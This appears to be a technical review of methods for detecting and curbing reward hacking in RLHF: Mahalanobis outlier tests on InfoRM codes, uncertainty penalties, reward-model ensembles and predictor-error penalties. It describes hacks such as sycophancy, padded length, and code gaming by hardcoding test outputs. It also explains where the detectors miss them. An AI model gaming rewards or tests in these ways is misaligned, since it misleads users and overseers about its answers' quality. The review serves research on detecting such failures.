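The 2025 extension replaces the index with a statistical test. The developer collects the starting model's responses to a set of prompts, passes them through InfoRM and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their codes. For a response by the trained policy with code s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

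D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

If the starting model's codes are Gaussian with k dimensions, their D² values follow a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. A response's p-value is the probability that a draw from this distribution is at least as large as the response's D². The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01.

With two dimensions, the p-value has a simple formula:

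p = exp(−D²/2).

The p-value equals 0.01 when D² = 2 × log 100 = 9.21, so the cut-off is D = 3.03. Suppose the starting model's codes have a standard deviation of 2 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, with no correlation. A response 4 units from the mean in the first direction has D = 2 and p = 0.14, so it passes. A response 2 units from the mean in the second direction has D = 4 and p = 0.0003, so the test flags it. Euclidean distance would rank the first response as more extreme.

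If 60 of 1,000 responses lie beyond the cut-off, the MOP is 6%. For new responses from the starting model, the MOP should be about 1%, which gives the measure a baseline that the earlier index lacked.

### More dimensions change what the test notices

InfoRM's codes have far more than two dimensions; Miao and colleagues tried 128 and 256. The following figures, for an exact Gaussian, show how the number of dimensions affects the test.

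| | 2 dimensions | 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of a normal response from the mean | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| Distance at which p = 0.01 | 3.03 | 13.0 |
| Share flagged if codes spread 15% wider in every direction | 3% | 50% |
| Share flagged if codes shift by 4 standard deviations in one direction | 87% | 9% |

With 128 dimensions, a normal response is 11.3 from the mean, and the cut-off is only 15% further out. The test therefore detects a slight change in every direction but usually misses a large change in one direction, because normal variation in the other 127 hides it. MOP could be 50% for a policy that has become a little more varied in every respect without any hacking, and only 9% for a policy that has learned a single new hack.

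These figures may not match the team's own results, because the team transforms the codes before testing them. A footnote describes the transformation as "a locality-preserving mapping" that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers, but it doesn't name the mapping or give the number of dimensions afterwards, so another developer can't reproduce the p-values from the formula alone. If the team chose the mapping after seeing which responses were hacks, the separation would also look better on their data than on a new kind of hack.

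According to a second footnote, the team discards the starting model's responses that lie too far from the mean before fitting the Gaussian, which makes the rest look more Gaussian. But the starting model produced the discarded responses too, and the test will tend to flag others like them. Even if the codes are exactly Gaussian, keeping only the central 95% shrinks the fitted variance. In two dimensions, the variance falls by 16%, and the test flags 2.1% of normal responses instead of 1%. The error could be much larger if the real codes have heavy tails or form several clusters.

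A developer can check for this by running the finished test on new, unfiltered responses from the starting model. A result well above 1% would mean the p-values are wrong, although a rise in MOP during training could still be informative.

### Evidence from four language models

In their main experiments, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then trained policies with PPO on equal numbers of prompts from the two datasets. GPT-4 labelled the policies' responses as hacked or normal.

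Across 15 prompt datasets, the hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the normal ones, which stayed close to the starting model's responses. This comparison is better than the one used for the token-level check, which mixed responses from early and late in training. Here the hacked and normal responses came from the same trained policy, so general drift during training can't by itself explain the difference.

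With a standard reward model, the MOP was low early in training and rose sharply later. The rise roughly coincided with a fall in the policy's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4. With InfoRM as the reward model, the MOP stayed low.

An appendix on the measure's reliability repeats the training curves for Llama2-7B on all 15 datasets. The MOP rises when outliers appear in plots of the latent space. This confirms that the MOP counts outliers correctly, but the link between outliers and hacking depends on the GPT-4 labels.

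The two papers present that link in plots. They don't report AUROC, the share of hacks caught or the share of normal responses flagged, so readers can't compare the detector with others or estimate how many of its flags would be correct. The plots suggest good separation between normal responses and the hacks that GPT-4 labelled, but even a small false positive rate would matter early in training, when hacks are rare.

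Miao and colleagues also used the MOP to decide when to stop training. On Llama2-7B, stopping early improved the policy trained against the standard reward model greatly, enough to beat a policy trained with a KL penalty. This is probably the best use of the measure, because it requires only a visible rise in the total. But the experiment doesn't show that the latent space was needed, since stopping at a chosen KL divergence or after a fixed number of steps might have worked too.

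The MOP also helped in choosing β. It rose late in training when β was below 0.1 and stayed low when β was 0.1 or above. The win rate was highest at 0.1. A developer without a gold model could therefore use the MOP to help choose β, although a policy that barely changes would also have a low MOP.

### The hacks that GPT-4 looked for

Under the instructions given to GPT-4, a response counts as hacked if it severely repeats itself, refuses an ordinary request out of excessive caution, or strays far from the question. One example response answers a question about odd Christmas traditions with a reasonable list, then adds several sentences of good wishes, including "Have fun and stay curious." Another explains what soil a cactus needs, then wishes the reader luck and starts explaining how to move a succulent outdoors.

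Repetitive, over-cautious and off-topic responses are bad in ways that also make them unusual. A false answer in a normal tone, or an argument that flatters the reader, fits none of these three descriptions, so GPT-4 would probably label it normal. If the detector also passed it, the experiment would count that as a success. The results therefore support the claim that the three kinds of response are outliers, but provide little evidence about other hacks.

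A developer could also look for all three kinds with simpler checks, such as counting refusals, measuring length or searching for repeated sentences. Miao and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with Euclidean and cosine distance, but not with checks like these. A latent distance would be more valuable if it found hacks that the simpler checks missed.

### Why the other distances failed

In the comparison of distances, which used Llama2-7B and AlpacaFarm prompts, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked from normal responses. The two groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and nearly all responses had cosine distances close to zero. This casts some doubt on the 2024 index, which relied on Euclidean distance, although the index measured distance to the nearest starting response instead of the mean.

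The training loss pulls each code towards a standard Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. If the starting model's codes had that shape, Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance would be almost equal. Since Mahalanobis distance worked and Euclidean distance didn't, the codes must vary much more in some directions than in others, and the hacks must differ from normal responses in directions where normal responses hardly vary.

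Those could be directions that the reward network uses to recognise a rare fault. They could also be directions that the bottleneck has nearly switched off, where the encoder's mean is close to zero for every normal text. Dividing by the tiny spread then turns a slight movement into a large distance. The detector would still work in that case, but a large distance would be weak evidence about whether the reward was wrong.

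### Ordinary reward models

Miao and colleagues warn that the method doesn't carry over to reward models without a bottleneck, which are the kind most developers have. In the latent space of a standard reward model, responses are more scattered, and some outliers are normal responses. This is probably because the model's representation keeps much information about topic and style that has no bearing on preference, so an answer on an unusual topic can lie as far from the mean as a hack.

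The evidence for this limit is weaker than the evidence for the detector. It consists of plots made with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbours together. Since t-SNE doesn't preserve large distances, a group that looks isolated in the plot may not be far away in the original space. Mahalanobis distance computed on a standard reward model's full representation might work better than the plots suggest.

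A developer can also keep the existing reward model and train InfoRM only as a detector. The clearest results in the 2025 extension come from this arrangement, in which a standard reward model trained the policy and InfoRM measured the outliers, so the detector was separate from the network that the policy was exploiting. The developer needs the preference data to train this second reward model.

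### A penalty on the same distance

The extension also uses the distance as a penalty, called IBL (information bottleneck latent) regularisation. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − γ·D(x, y),

where γ is 0.1 in the recommended setting. The penalty applies once to the whole response, whereas a KL penalty applies to every token. A policy can therefore reword an answer completely at no cost if the code stays the same.

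With 128 dimensions and Gaussian codes, a normal response loses 0.1 × 11.3 = 1.13 points to the penalty. A response at the p = 0.01 cut-off loses 1.30 points, only 0.17 more, so the penalty barely discourages mild outliers. A response at a distance of 40 loses 4 points. A response exactly at the mean would lose nothing, even though the starting model almost never produces one that close. The penalty therefore gives the policy a small incentive to write responses that are unusually close to the mean.

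The table gives the lead of the policy trained with the IBL penalty, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. All the policies used InfoRM as the reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts with Llama3-8B, for example, GPT-4 preferred the IBL policy to the one trained with a KL penalty in 62.4% of comparisons, preferred the KL policy in 16.8% and called a tie in 20.8%, so the IBL policy's lead was 45.6 percentage points.

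| Language model | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Helpfulness, against KL | Harmlessness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.0 | 44.0 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.0 | 45.6 | 25.7 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 | 34.8 | 21.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 | 34.2 | 15.2 | 4.1 |

Miao and colleagues report that InfoRM without a penalty eliminated obvious hacking on the helpfulness prompts but left some on the harmlessness prompts. On harmlessness, the IBL penalty helped a good deal, but a KL penalty did nearly as well. On helpfulness, the IBL version was only slightly better than no penalty and far better than the KL version. The IBL penalty therefore seems to improve on KL mainly by doing less harm where there is little hacking to prevent. That is useful because one policy has to handle both kinds of prompt, but it isn't evidence that latent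 distance catches many more hacks than KL does.

When the team used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which lowers the risk of hacking, the penalty's harmlessness lead over training without a penalty fell to 8.7 points. This is consistent with the penalty working by suppressing hacks.

The bottleneck alone did not always work as well as a penalty. On harmlessness, InfoRM without a penalty did slightly worse than a standard reward model with a KL penalty when the base was Llama3-8B, with 25.1% wins and 27.3% losses. The gap was larger with Qwen2.5-7B, with 29.7% wins and 37.8% losses.

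The MOP stayed very low in the runs with the IBL penalty. The penalty trains the policy to reduce the distance that the MOP is based on, so a low MOP is not independent evidence that hacking stopped. The win rates and the GPT-4 labels are better evidence.

The extension also claims that the new penalty takes much less computation than KL. It counts k² operations for the penalty on a k-dimensional code, and one operation per vocabulary entry for KL, with vocabularies of 30,000 to 150,000 entries. For k = 128, k² is about 16,000, but for k = 256 it is about 66,000, which is more than the smallest vocabulary. IBL probably saves more by not needing the starting model to score every response during training.

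### Is the penalty a form of pessimism?

Miao and colleagues argue that their penalty is equivalent to pessimism, which credits a response with only its lowest plausible reward. Their proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of the code h, so r = θᵀh for some list of weights θ. The preference data don't determine θ exactly. They leave a region of plausible weights around the estimate θ̂, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the lowest reward in that region is

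θ̂ᵀh − √B × √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

where B sets the size of the region. The second term grows when h points in a direction that the data say little about. Only differences in reward matter, so the proof can measure h from the starting model's mean, and the term becomes the Mahalanobis distance.

The algebra is a good reason to try the penalty, but several of its assumptions don't fit the experiments. InfoRM computes the reward from the code with a small multi-layer network, which isn't linear in general. The proof also starts from the worst case for the policy as a whole, then switches to a separate worst case for each response. The two are equal only in special cases, and the second is more cautious.

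The largest gap concerns the matrix Σ. The covariance of the *differences* between the codes in each preference pair limits θ, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on those differences. The proof replaces this with the covariance of the starting model's codes by assuming that preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from the starting model. In the experiments, however, the starting models were trained on ShareGPT, but the preference pairs came from Anthropic's data. The assumption can't hold exactly in any case, because if both responses were independent draws from one distribution, a reward model could learn nothing from their codes about which one the labeller chose.

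A developer who has the preference pairs doesn't need this step, because they can easily compute the covariance of the differences directly from the pairs. Using that covariance would bring the penalty closer to the pessimism described in the proof, and would measure distance based on the differences the reward model learned from.

### Starting model or preference pairs

In the published version, the detector and the penalty both use the starting model's responses as their reference. The method therefore shares a weakness with the KL penalty, since it may flag a style that the starting model seldom uses even if labellers have often judged it. The bottleneck reduces this problem because a style that doesn't affect preference should barely change the code. But a style that labellers strongly prefer should change the code, so the method may still flag the kind of improvement that training is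 meant to produce.

A simple alternative would be to fit the Gaussian to the codes of the preference pairs, which InfoRM already computes during training, but this might not detect the same hacks. Anthropic's harmlessness data presumably contain many refusals that labellers preferred, so an over-cautious refusal could resemble responses in the pairs and still be an outlier among the starting model's responses. If so, the published detector catches these refusals because the policy's behaviour has changed, and the reward model may have misjudged them despite training on many refusals.

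## Embedding distance and disagreement between reward models

A density check treats an output's reward as unreliable when the output is unfamiliar. It may be possible to estimate reliability more directly, either from how tightly the preference data constrain the reward or from how much several reward models disagree about it.

### How tightly the data determine a reward

Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in their last layer, r = φᵀe, where e is the embedding of the prompt and response and φ is a list of weights. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, assume that the embedding is sound, because it comes largely from pretraining. They attribute the uncertainty to φ, which depends on the preference data alone, and measure it as

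U(e) = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + the sum of e eᵀ over all responses in the preference data,

where b sets the level of confidence and λI is a small term that makes M invertible.

Suppose there are two dimensions and M = diag(100, 1), so the training embeddings extend far along the first dimension and little along the second. The embedding (3, 0) gives √(9/100) = 0.3, and (0, 3) gives √(9/1) = 3. With b = 1, the data determine the first weight to within 0.1 and the second to within 1, so the rewards for these embeddings could be wrong by 0.3 and 3 points, respectively.

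Apart from b, this is a Mahalanobis distance measured from zero instead of from the mean. It therefore ranks outputs in the same order as a Gaussian density centred at zero. Unlike a fitted density, it depends on the amount of data, so four times as many comparisons of the same kind would roughly halve √(eᵀM⁻¹e). It can also be low where data are rare. If the training embeddings all lie near 1 or 9 in some direction, a response at 5 is unusual, but the two clusters determine a linear reward at 5 very well.

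As a measure of evidence, however, M has the same flaw as the covariance in the InfoRM penalty, because it is built from the embeddings and not from the differences between them within each pair. A feature that always has the same value in both responses can therefore make U small, even though the comparisons provide no information about its weight. The proof uses a step from problems where every item has its own label, but the responses in a preference pair don't have their own labels.

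The proof also assumes an infinitely wide network. In practice, Zhang and colleagues chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by watching training runs, so U ranks responses but does not guarantee a limit on the error.

### Does the uncertainty track the error?

Zhang and colleagues tested U on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on Reddit summaries. The gold models had 13 billion parameters, and the proxies and policies had 7 billion. They flipped 30% of the gold model's labels and trained the policies without a KL penalty to provoke overoptimisation. Every ten steps they recorded the gold reward, the proxy reward and U.

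U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are somewhat larger than the single proxy, followed the gap less closely, especially on summaries. Five such models did no better. A Gaussian process, which also estimates uncertainty from the embeddings, did about as well as U on dialogues. On summaries, it gave a false alarm between steps 100 and 500, when its estimate rose although the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

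These results are shown only as plots, with no AUROC or false positive rate. As in the BSPO comparison, the samples come from the whole training run, so general drift could explain part of the correlation. The comparison with the small ensemble is more informative, since both measures were computed on the same samples.

### One worst case for the whole policy

A developer could subtract U from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues consider this too cautious, because it assumes a separate worst case for every response. Their method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), finds the single set of plausible weights φ that is worst for the policy as a whole. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of some reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The policy then maximises

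φ̂ᵀg − b × √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

minus the usual KL penalty, where φ̂ is the estimated set of weights.

With M = diag(100, 1), suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, and their embeddings differ from the reference average by (0, 3) and (0, −3). Penalizing each response separately would give an average penalty of 3b. AdvPO's penalty is zero, because the two differences average to g = (0, 0). If an error in the second weight overrates one response, it underrates the other by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the policy's average reward. AdvPO is therefore a training method and not a detector, since it doesn't assess either response individually.

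In a second experiment, the team trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on real human preferences. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Comparison | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| U subtracted from each reward, against PPO | 6.5 | 20 |
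| U subtracted from each reward, against a three-model ensemble | 8.5 | 38 |
| AdvPO, against PPO | 11 | 57 |
| AdvPO, against PPO with reference responses | 10 | 16 |
| AdvPO, against U subtracted from each reward | 11.5 | 37 |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without reference responses | 6 | 57 |

Much of AdvPO's lead on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. The lead shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO also used them. With only 100 prompts, that 16-point lead has a standard error of about 10. The first two rows are better evidence for U itself, because neither policy used reference responses there.

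### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons, and the amount by which their scores differ is used to estimate uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores into a reward for training the policy: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). Like Gao and colleagues, they used a much larger gold model as the truth. The table applies the three methods to invented scores from five models, with a multiple of 0.5.

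| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 3, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Hack that fools one model | 8, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Hack that fools every model | 8, 8, 7, 8, 8 | 7.8 | 7 | 7.7 |

Coste and colleagues point out that averaging the reward models' scores doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a single faulty model. Using the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model does not overestimate the response. None of the rules for combining scores helps with a hack that fools every model.

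Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression,

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where β is the weight on the KL penalty. As β grows the expression approaches the mean, and as β shrinks it approaches the lowest score. Expanding it to second order gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so a multiple of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. The full expression at β = 1 gives the hack that fools one model a score of 1.9, whereas the variance rule gives −0.2, which is lower than any of the five models did. The variance rule can therefore be far harsher than the principle behind it when a single score is much too high. That helps against hacks, but it would also punish a good answer that only one model recognised.

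### Errors that the models share

An ensemble is useful only if its members make different mistakes. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023) shows that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards to a policy's outputs. Optimisation, even by best-of-n, favours outputs on which the models are likely to disagree, which is encouraging for ensembles.

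But they also found that the random seed used in *pretraining* the reward model heavily influences the resulting policy. Most ensembles start from one pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning, so their members inherit the same representation of text. If that representation doesn't distinguish a confident tone from accuracy, they can all overrate the same confident answer, and their agreement will look like certainty. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites the finding that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately. But few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times, and separate pretraining wouldn't remove errors that come from the labels. If labellers favoured long answers, every model trained on their choices will learn to favour them.

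Later work mostly made ensembles more efficient, which tends to make their members more alike. *Scalable Ensembling* trains one shared network with a separate final layer for each reward and takes the lowest score. According to *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), ensembles that vary only the last layer bring limited improvement in best-of-n, while ensembles of LoRA adapters (small sets of weights added to a fixed model) do about as well as full ensembles. Other researchers found plain LoRA ensembles too uniform and added a training term to make the members differ.

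### A reward with a width

A single network can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the reward model (PURM) gives each response a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single score. The probability that a labeller prefers one response to another is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, averaged over random draws of both rewards.

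Ordinary preference pairs are enough to train the widths. If the preferred response's mean reward is 2 points higher, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.88 when the distributions have no width, but only 0.78 when the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 2. If the mean is 2 points lower, the same width raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.22. Training therefore narrows the distributions for pairs the model ranks correctly and widens them for pairs it ranks incorrectly.

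Sun and colleagues do not use the width itself as the uncertainty. They use the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses. For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the overlap is

√(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

This measure is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart. The reasoning is that a model can be unsure of the exact reward and still be sure that it is higher than the other rewards.

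This reasoning is a problem for detecting reward hacking, because a response with an extreme reward barely overlaps with the others and so counts as certain. If the other responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a response with a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.88, while one with a mean of 8 has an overlap of 0.0003. At the penalty weight of 10 that Sun and colleagues used, the first response loses 8.8 points and the second loses almost nothing. Even if the extreme response had a standard deviation of 8, it would lose only 3.9 points. The energy score from Scale AI has the same fault, because it treats high rewards as a sign of familiarity.

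The uncertainty was more sensible in tests on whole datasets. It rose as Sun and colleagues reversed more of the training labels, peaked when half were reversed, and then fell, as it should, because a fully reversed dataset is consistent again. It was also higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on ordinary chat, while the disagreement in a five-model ensemble hardly varied. But these tests measured the overlap among responses within each dataset, which is also high if the rewards are just close together, so they don't show that an unfamiliar response would stand out among ordinary ones.

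The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 8-billion-parameter reward models. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The untrained policy won 14.6% of comparisons.

| Reward | Step at which the win rate peaked | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single standard model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, lowest | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, mean minus variance | 896 | 47.8% |
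| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the peak by 40% but hardly changed its height, so a developer who could stop the single-model run at the right moment would have lost little by not using an ensemble. PURM both delayed the peak and raised it. Without its penalty, PURM did about as well as the standard model, and penalising the plain standard deviation worked less well than penalising the overlap. The penalty evidently helped, but given how the formula treats extreme rewards, it is doubtful that it worked by identifying unreliable ones. During training, the overlap was measured against other responses from the same run, not against the reward data.

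More recent methods change how the uncertainty enters training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reweights each response's training signal so that uncertain scores influence the policy less. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines uncertainty in the model with uncertainty in people's preferences and discounts the reward for both.

### Penalising a predictor's mistakes

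Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, treat reward hacking in best-of-n as the selection of out-of-distribution responses. Their method reverses an older technique for exploration, in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations where a predictor makes large errors. They train a small network P to reproduce the internal features T of a frozen reward model on typical responses, and then score each candidate as

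r(x, y) − λ × ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

The predictor should make small errors on responses like those it trained on and larger errors on others. Its error can therefore indicate how familiar a response is without computing a probability or assuming a Gaussian distribution.

Yu and colleagues use a simplified linear model to show why this can work. They assume that the learned reward is right for features that appear in the training data and wrong for all others, and that true quality depends only on the features in the training data. Training never changes the predictor's weights on the other features, so its error is larger for responses that contain more of them. If the false part of the reward varies as much as the true part, best-of-n loses 29% of the achievable gain, however large n is. With the penalty, the fraction lost approaches zero as n grows.

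The experiments don't quite match this theory. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on the language model's own responses, which in the theory contain the unfamiliar features too. A linear predictor trained on those would learn the target everywhere, and its error would fall to zero. The theory also doesn't allow for a good answer whose merits are unfamiliar.

The team tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an OpenAssistant reward model and up to n = 512 candidates per problem. The predictor was trained only on responses to training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the peak accuracy for any n, and then the accuracy at n = 512.

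| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty raised peak accuracy on GSM8K by 3.3 percentage points and prevented most of the later fall. Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but these are relative gains, and the larger one compares their method's peak with the reward model's final accuracy. On the two less familiar benchmarks, ignoring the reward model altogether worked better. The reward model did so badly outside its usual material that the results are a weak guide to what the penalty would add to a good reward model.

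Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the marker that the prompt required before the final number. In another example, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th to first. The experiments don't include a baseline that rejects answers without the marker, which would be useful.

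Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 81.0% with the reward model's features as the target, but never exceeded 74.9% with a random network as the target, as in the original exploration technique. More accurate predictors were worse detectors. Full-sized predictors had about half the error of small ones, but final accuracy was 78.4% to 80.2% with the full-sized predictors, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the small ones. A predictor that is too capable also reproduces the features of unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

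### Where the signals part

Density and prediction error measure how rare a response is. The embedding term is meant to measure how much evidence the labels provide about the response's reward, and an ensemble measures whether models from different training runs assign it the same reward. Rarity, weak evidence and disagreement often occur together, since the labels tend to provide little evidence about the rewards of rare responses, so models can assign them different rewards.

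Suppose, however, that the two responses in every preference pair cite the same number of sources, from none to ten, and differ only in accuracy. A policy then learns to cite ten sources every time. Such responses are common in the reward data, so their density is high and a predictor trained on that data makes small errors. But no labeller compared responses with different numbers of citations, so the labels provide no evidence about whether citations make a response better. An uncertainty term built from differences between embeddings would be large here, but the published version, which sums the embeddings themselves, could be small.

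Whether the ensemble's members disagree depends on their initial weights. Training leaves the weight on citations roughly where it started, so three models with separate pretraining might have weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 points per citation. Ten citations would then change their scores by 3, −2 and 1 points, which is an obvious disagreement. Three models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network might all have a weight of about 0.3. Ten citations would then raise all three scores by about 3 points, although none of the models learned this from a labeller.

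## Hacks that resemble the data and good answers that do not

Every density check relies on hacked outputs being rare in the reference data and good outputs being common there. The gymnastics summary fits this pattern, but a hack can also consist of the kind of text that labellers saw every day, and a good answer can be unlike anything in the reference data.

### Faults that labellers rewarded

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. Quan and colleagues note that it can arise when human feedback rewards agreement over factual accuracy. Agreeable answers are then common in the preference data, often as the preferred response. A reward model that gives such an answer a high score is following a pattern in its training labels rather than extrapolating, so a check designed to catch extrapolation will miss it.

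Beigi and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. Llama-3.1-8B did so 34.1% of the time at the start and 67.6% of the time after PPO with no KL penalty.

A policy can make that change while staying very close to the starting model. If the rate rises equally for every prompt and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is

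0.676 × log(0.676/0.341) + 0.324 × log(0.324/0.659) = 0.23 nats.

With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 points per answer. A policy that gave in every time would be only 1.1 nats from the starting model, with a chi-squared divergence of 1.9, compared with 100,000 for the policy that occasionally wrote one very rare output. A single sycophantic answer is also hard to flag, because the starting model gives that kind of answer a third of the time.

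Length bias poses a similar problem. On a summarisation task, PPO raised the average length from 142 tokens to 341, while ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference summaries, rose only from 22.8 to 24.1. A check on total log-probability would probably flag good long summaries along with padded ones, and a check on average log-probability per token would flag neither.

The table gives more results for Llama-3.1-8B. Code gaming means passing visible tests by a trick, such as hardcoding the expected outputs. The last row uses tests that the policy never saw.

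| | Starting model | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | InfoRM | Reward model ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.7% | 49.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Summary length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 206 | 219 |
| ROUGE-L | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 36.1% | 40.6% |
| Held-out tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

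The KL penalty undid about 40% of the rise in both sycophancy and length, but only 25% of the rise in code gaming. InfoRM undid more of the rise in all three, but most of the rise in code gaming remained.

A fault can also become common in training data during development. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Policies learned to mention them, and the policies' outputs went into the fine-tuning data for new models, several of which then mentioned creatures excessively. A density check that used one of those new models as its reference would not flag mentions of goblins as unusual.

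### Good answers that the starting model seldom writes

Training is supposed to produce better answers than the starting model usually gives, and it can't do this without changing the distribution of outputs. If quality is normally distributed, the bound that Aouad and colleagues use implies that a gain of g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats. A gain of one standard deviation requires at least 0.5 nats, and a gain of three requires at least 4.5.

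The usual way of setting a threshold doesn't show how many good answers the check will flag after training. Suppose the cut-off flags 1% of the starting model's outputs. Answers at least three standard deviations above average in quality make up only 0.13% of those outputs, so the check could flag all of them and stay within 1%. If training then raised the average answer to that level, the check could flag half of the policy's outputs. A cut-off of 0.1% could still flag about three quarters of the answers at or above that level.

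Whether a density check flags a good answer depends on how it measures familiarity. A clear, correct answer may use more predictable words than a muddled one, in which case a likelihood check would pass it. But suppose all the proofs that labellers compared work through a long list of cases, and the policy finds a three-line argument. The reward model was not trained on proofs like this, so its score is unreliable and a flag is justified. A mathematician could review the flagged proof in a few minutes, but lowering its reward would train the policy to go back to the long list of cases.

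In the table, the KL penalty removed 26% of plain PPO's gain in helpfulness and 42% of its gain on held-out tests. On code, it therefore removed a larger share of the improvement than of the gaming. These figures don't show how a different penalty strength would change the trade-off.

### A trusted policy as the reference

An early attempt to detect hacking from unfamiliar behaviour examined whole policies. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained policies of different sizes in four simulated environments, using nine flawed proxy rewards. With five of these rewards, true reward fell as the policies became more capable. In four of those five cases the fall was sudden, and extrapolating from smaller policies would not have predicted it.

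Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether a detector could identify the bad policies without seeing the true reward. The detector gets a trusted policy, which people have verified to be acceptable though not the best possible. It runs the unknown policy and, at regular steps, compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the current state. Pan and colleagues measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence (the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint) or Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. They then took either the mean of these values over the run or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

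The table gives the AUROC for detecting problematic policies.

| Environment and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
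| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Pandemic policy, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

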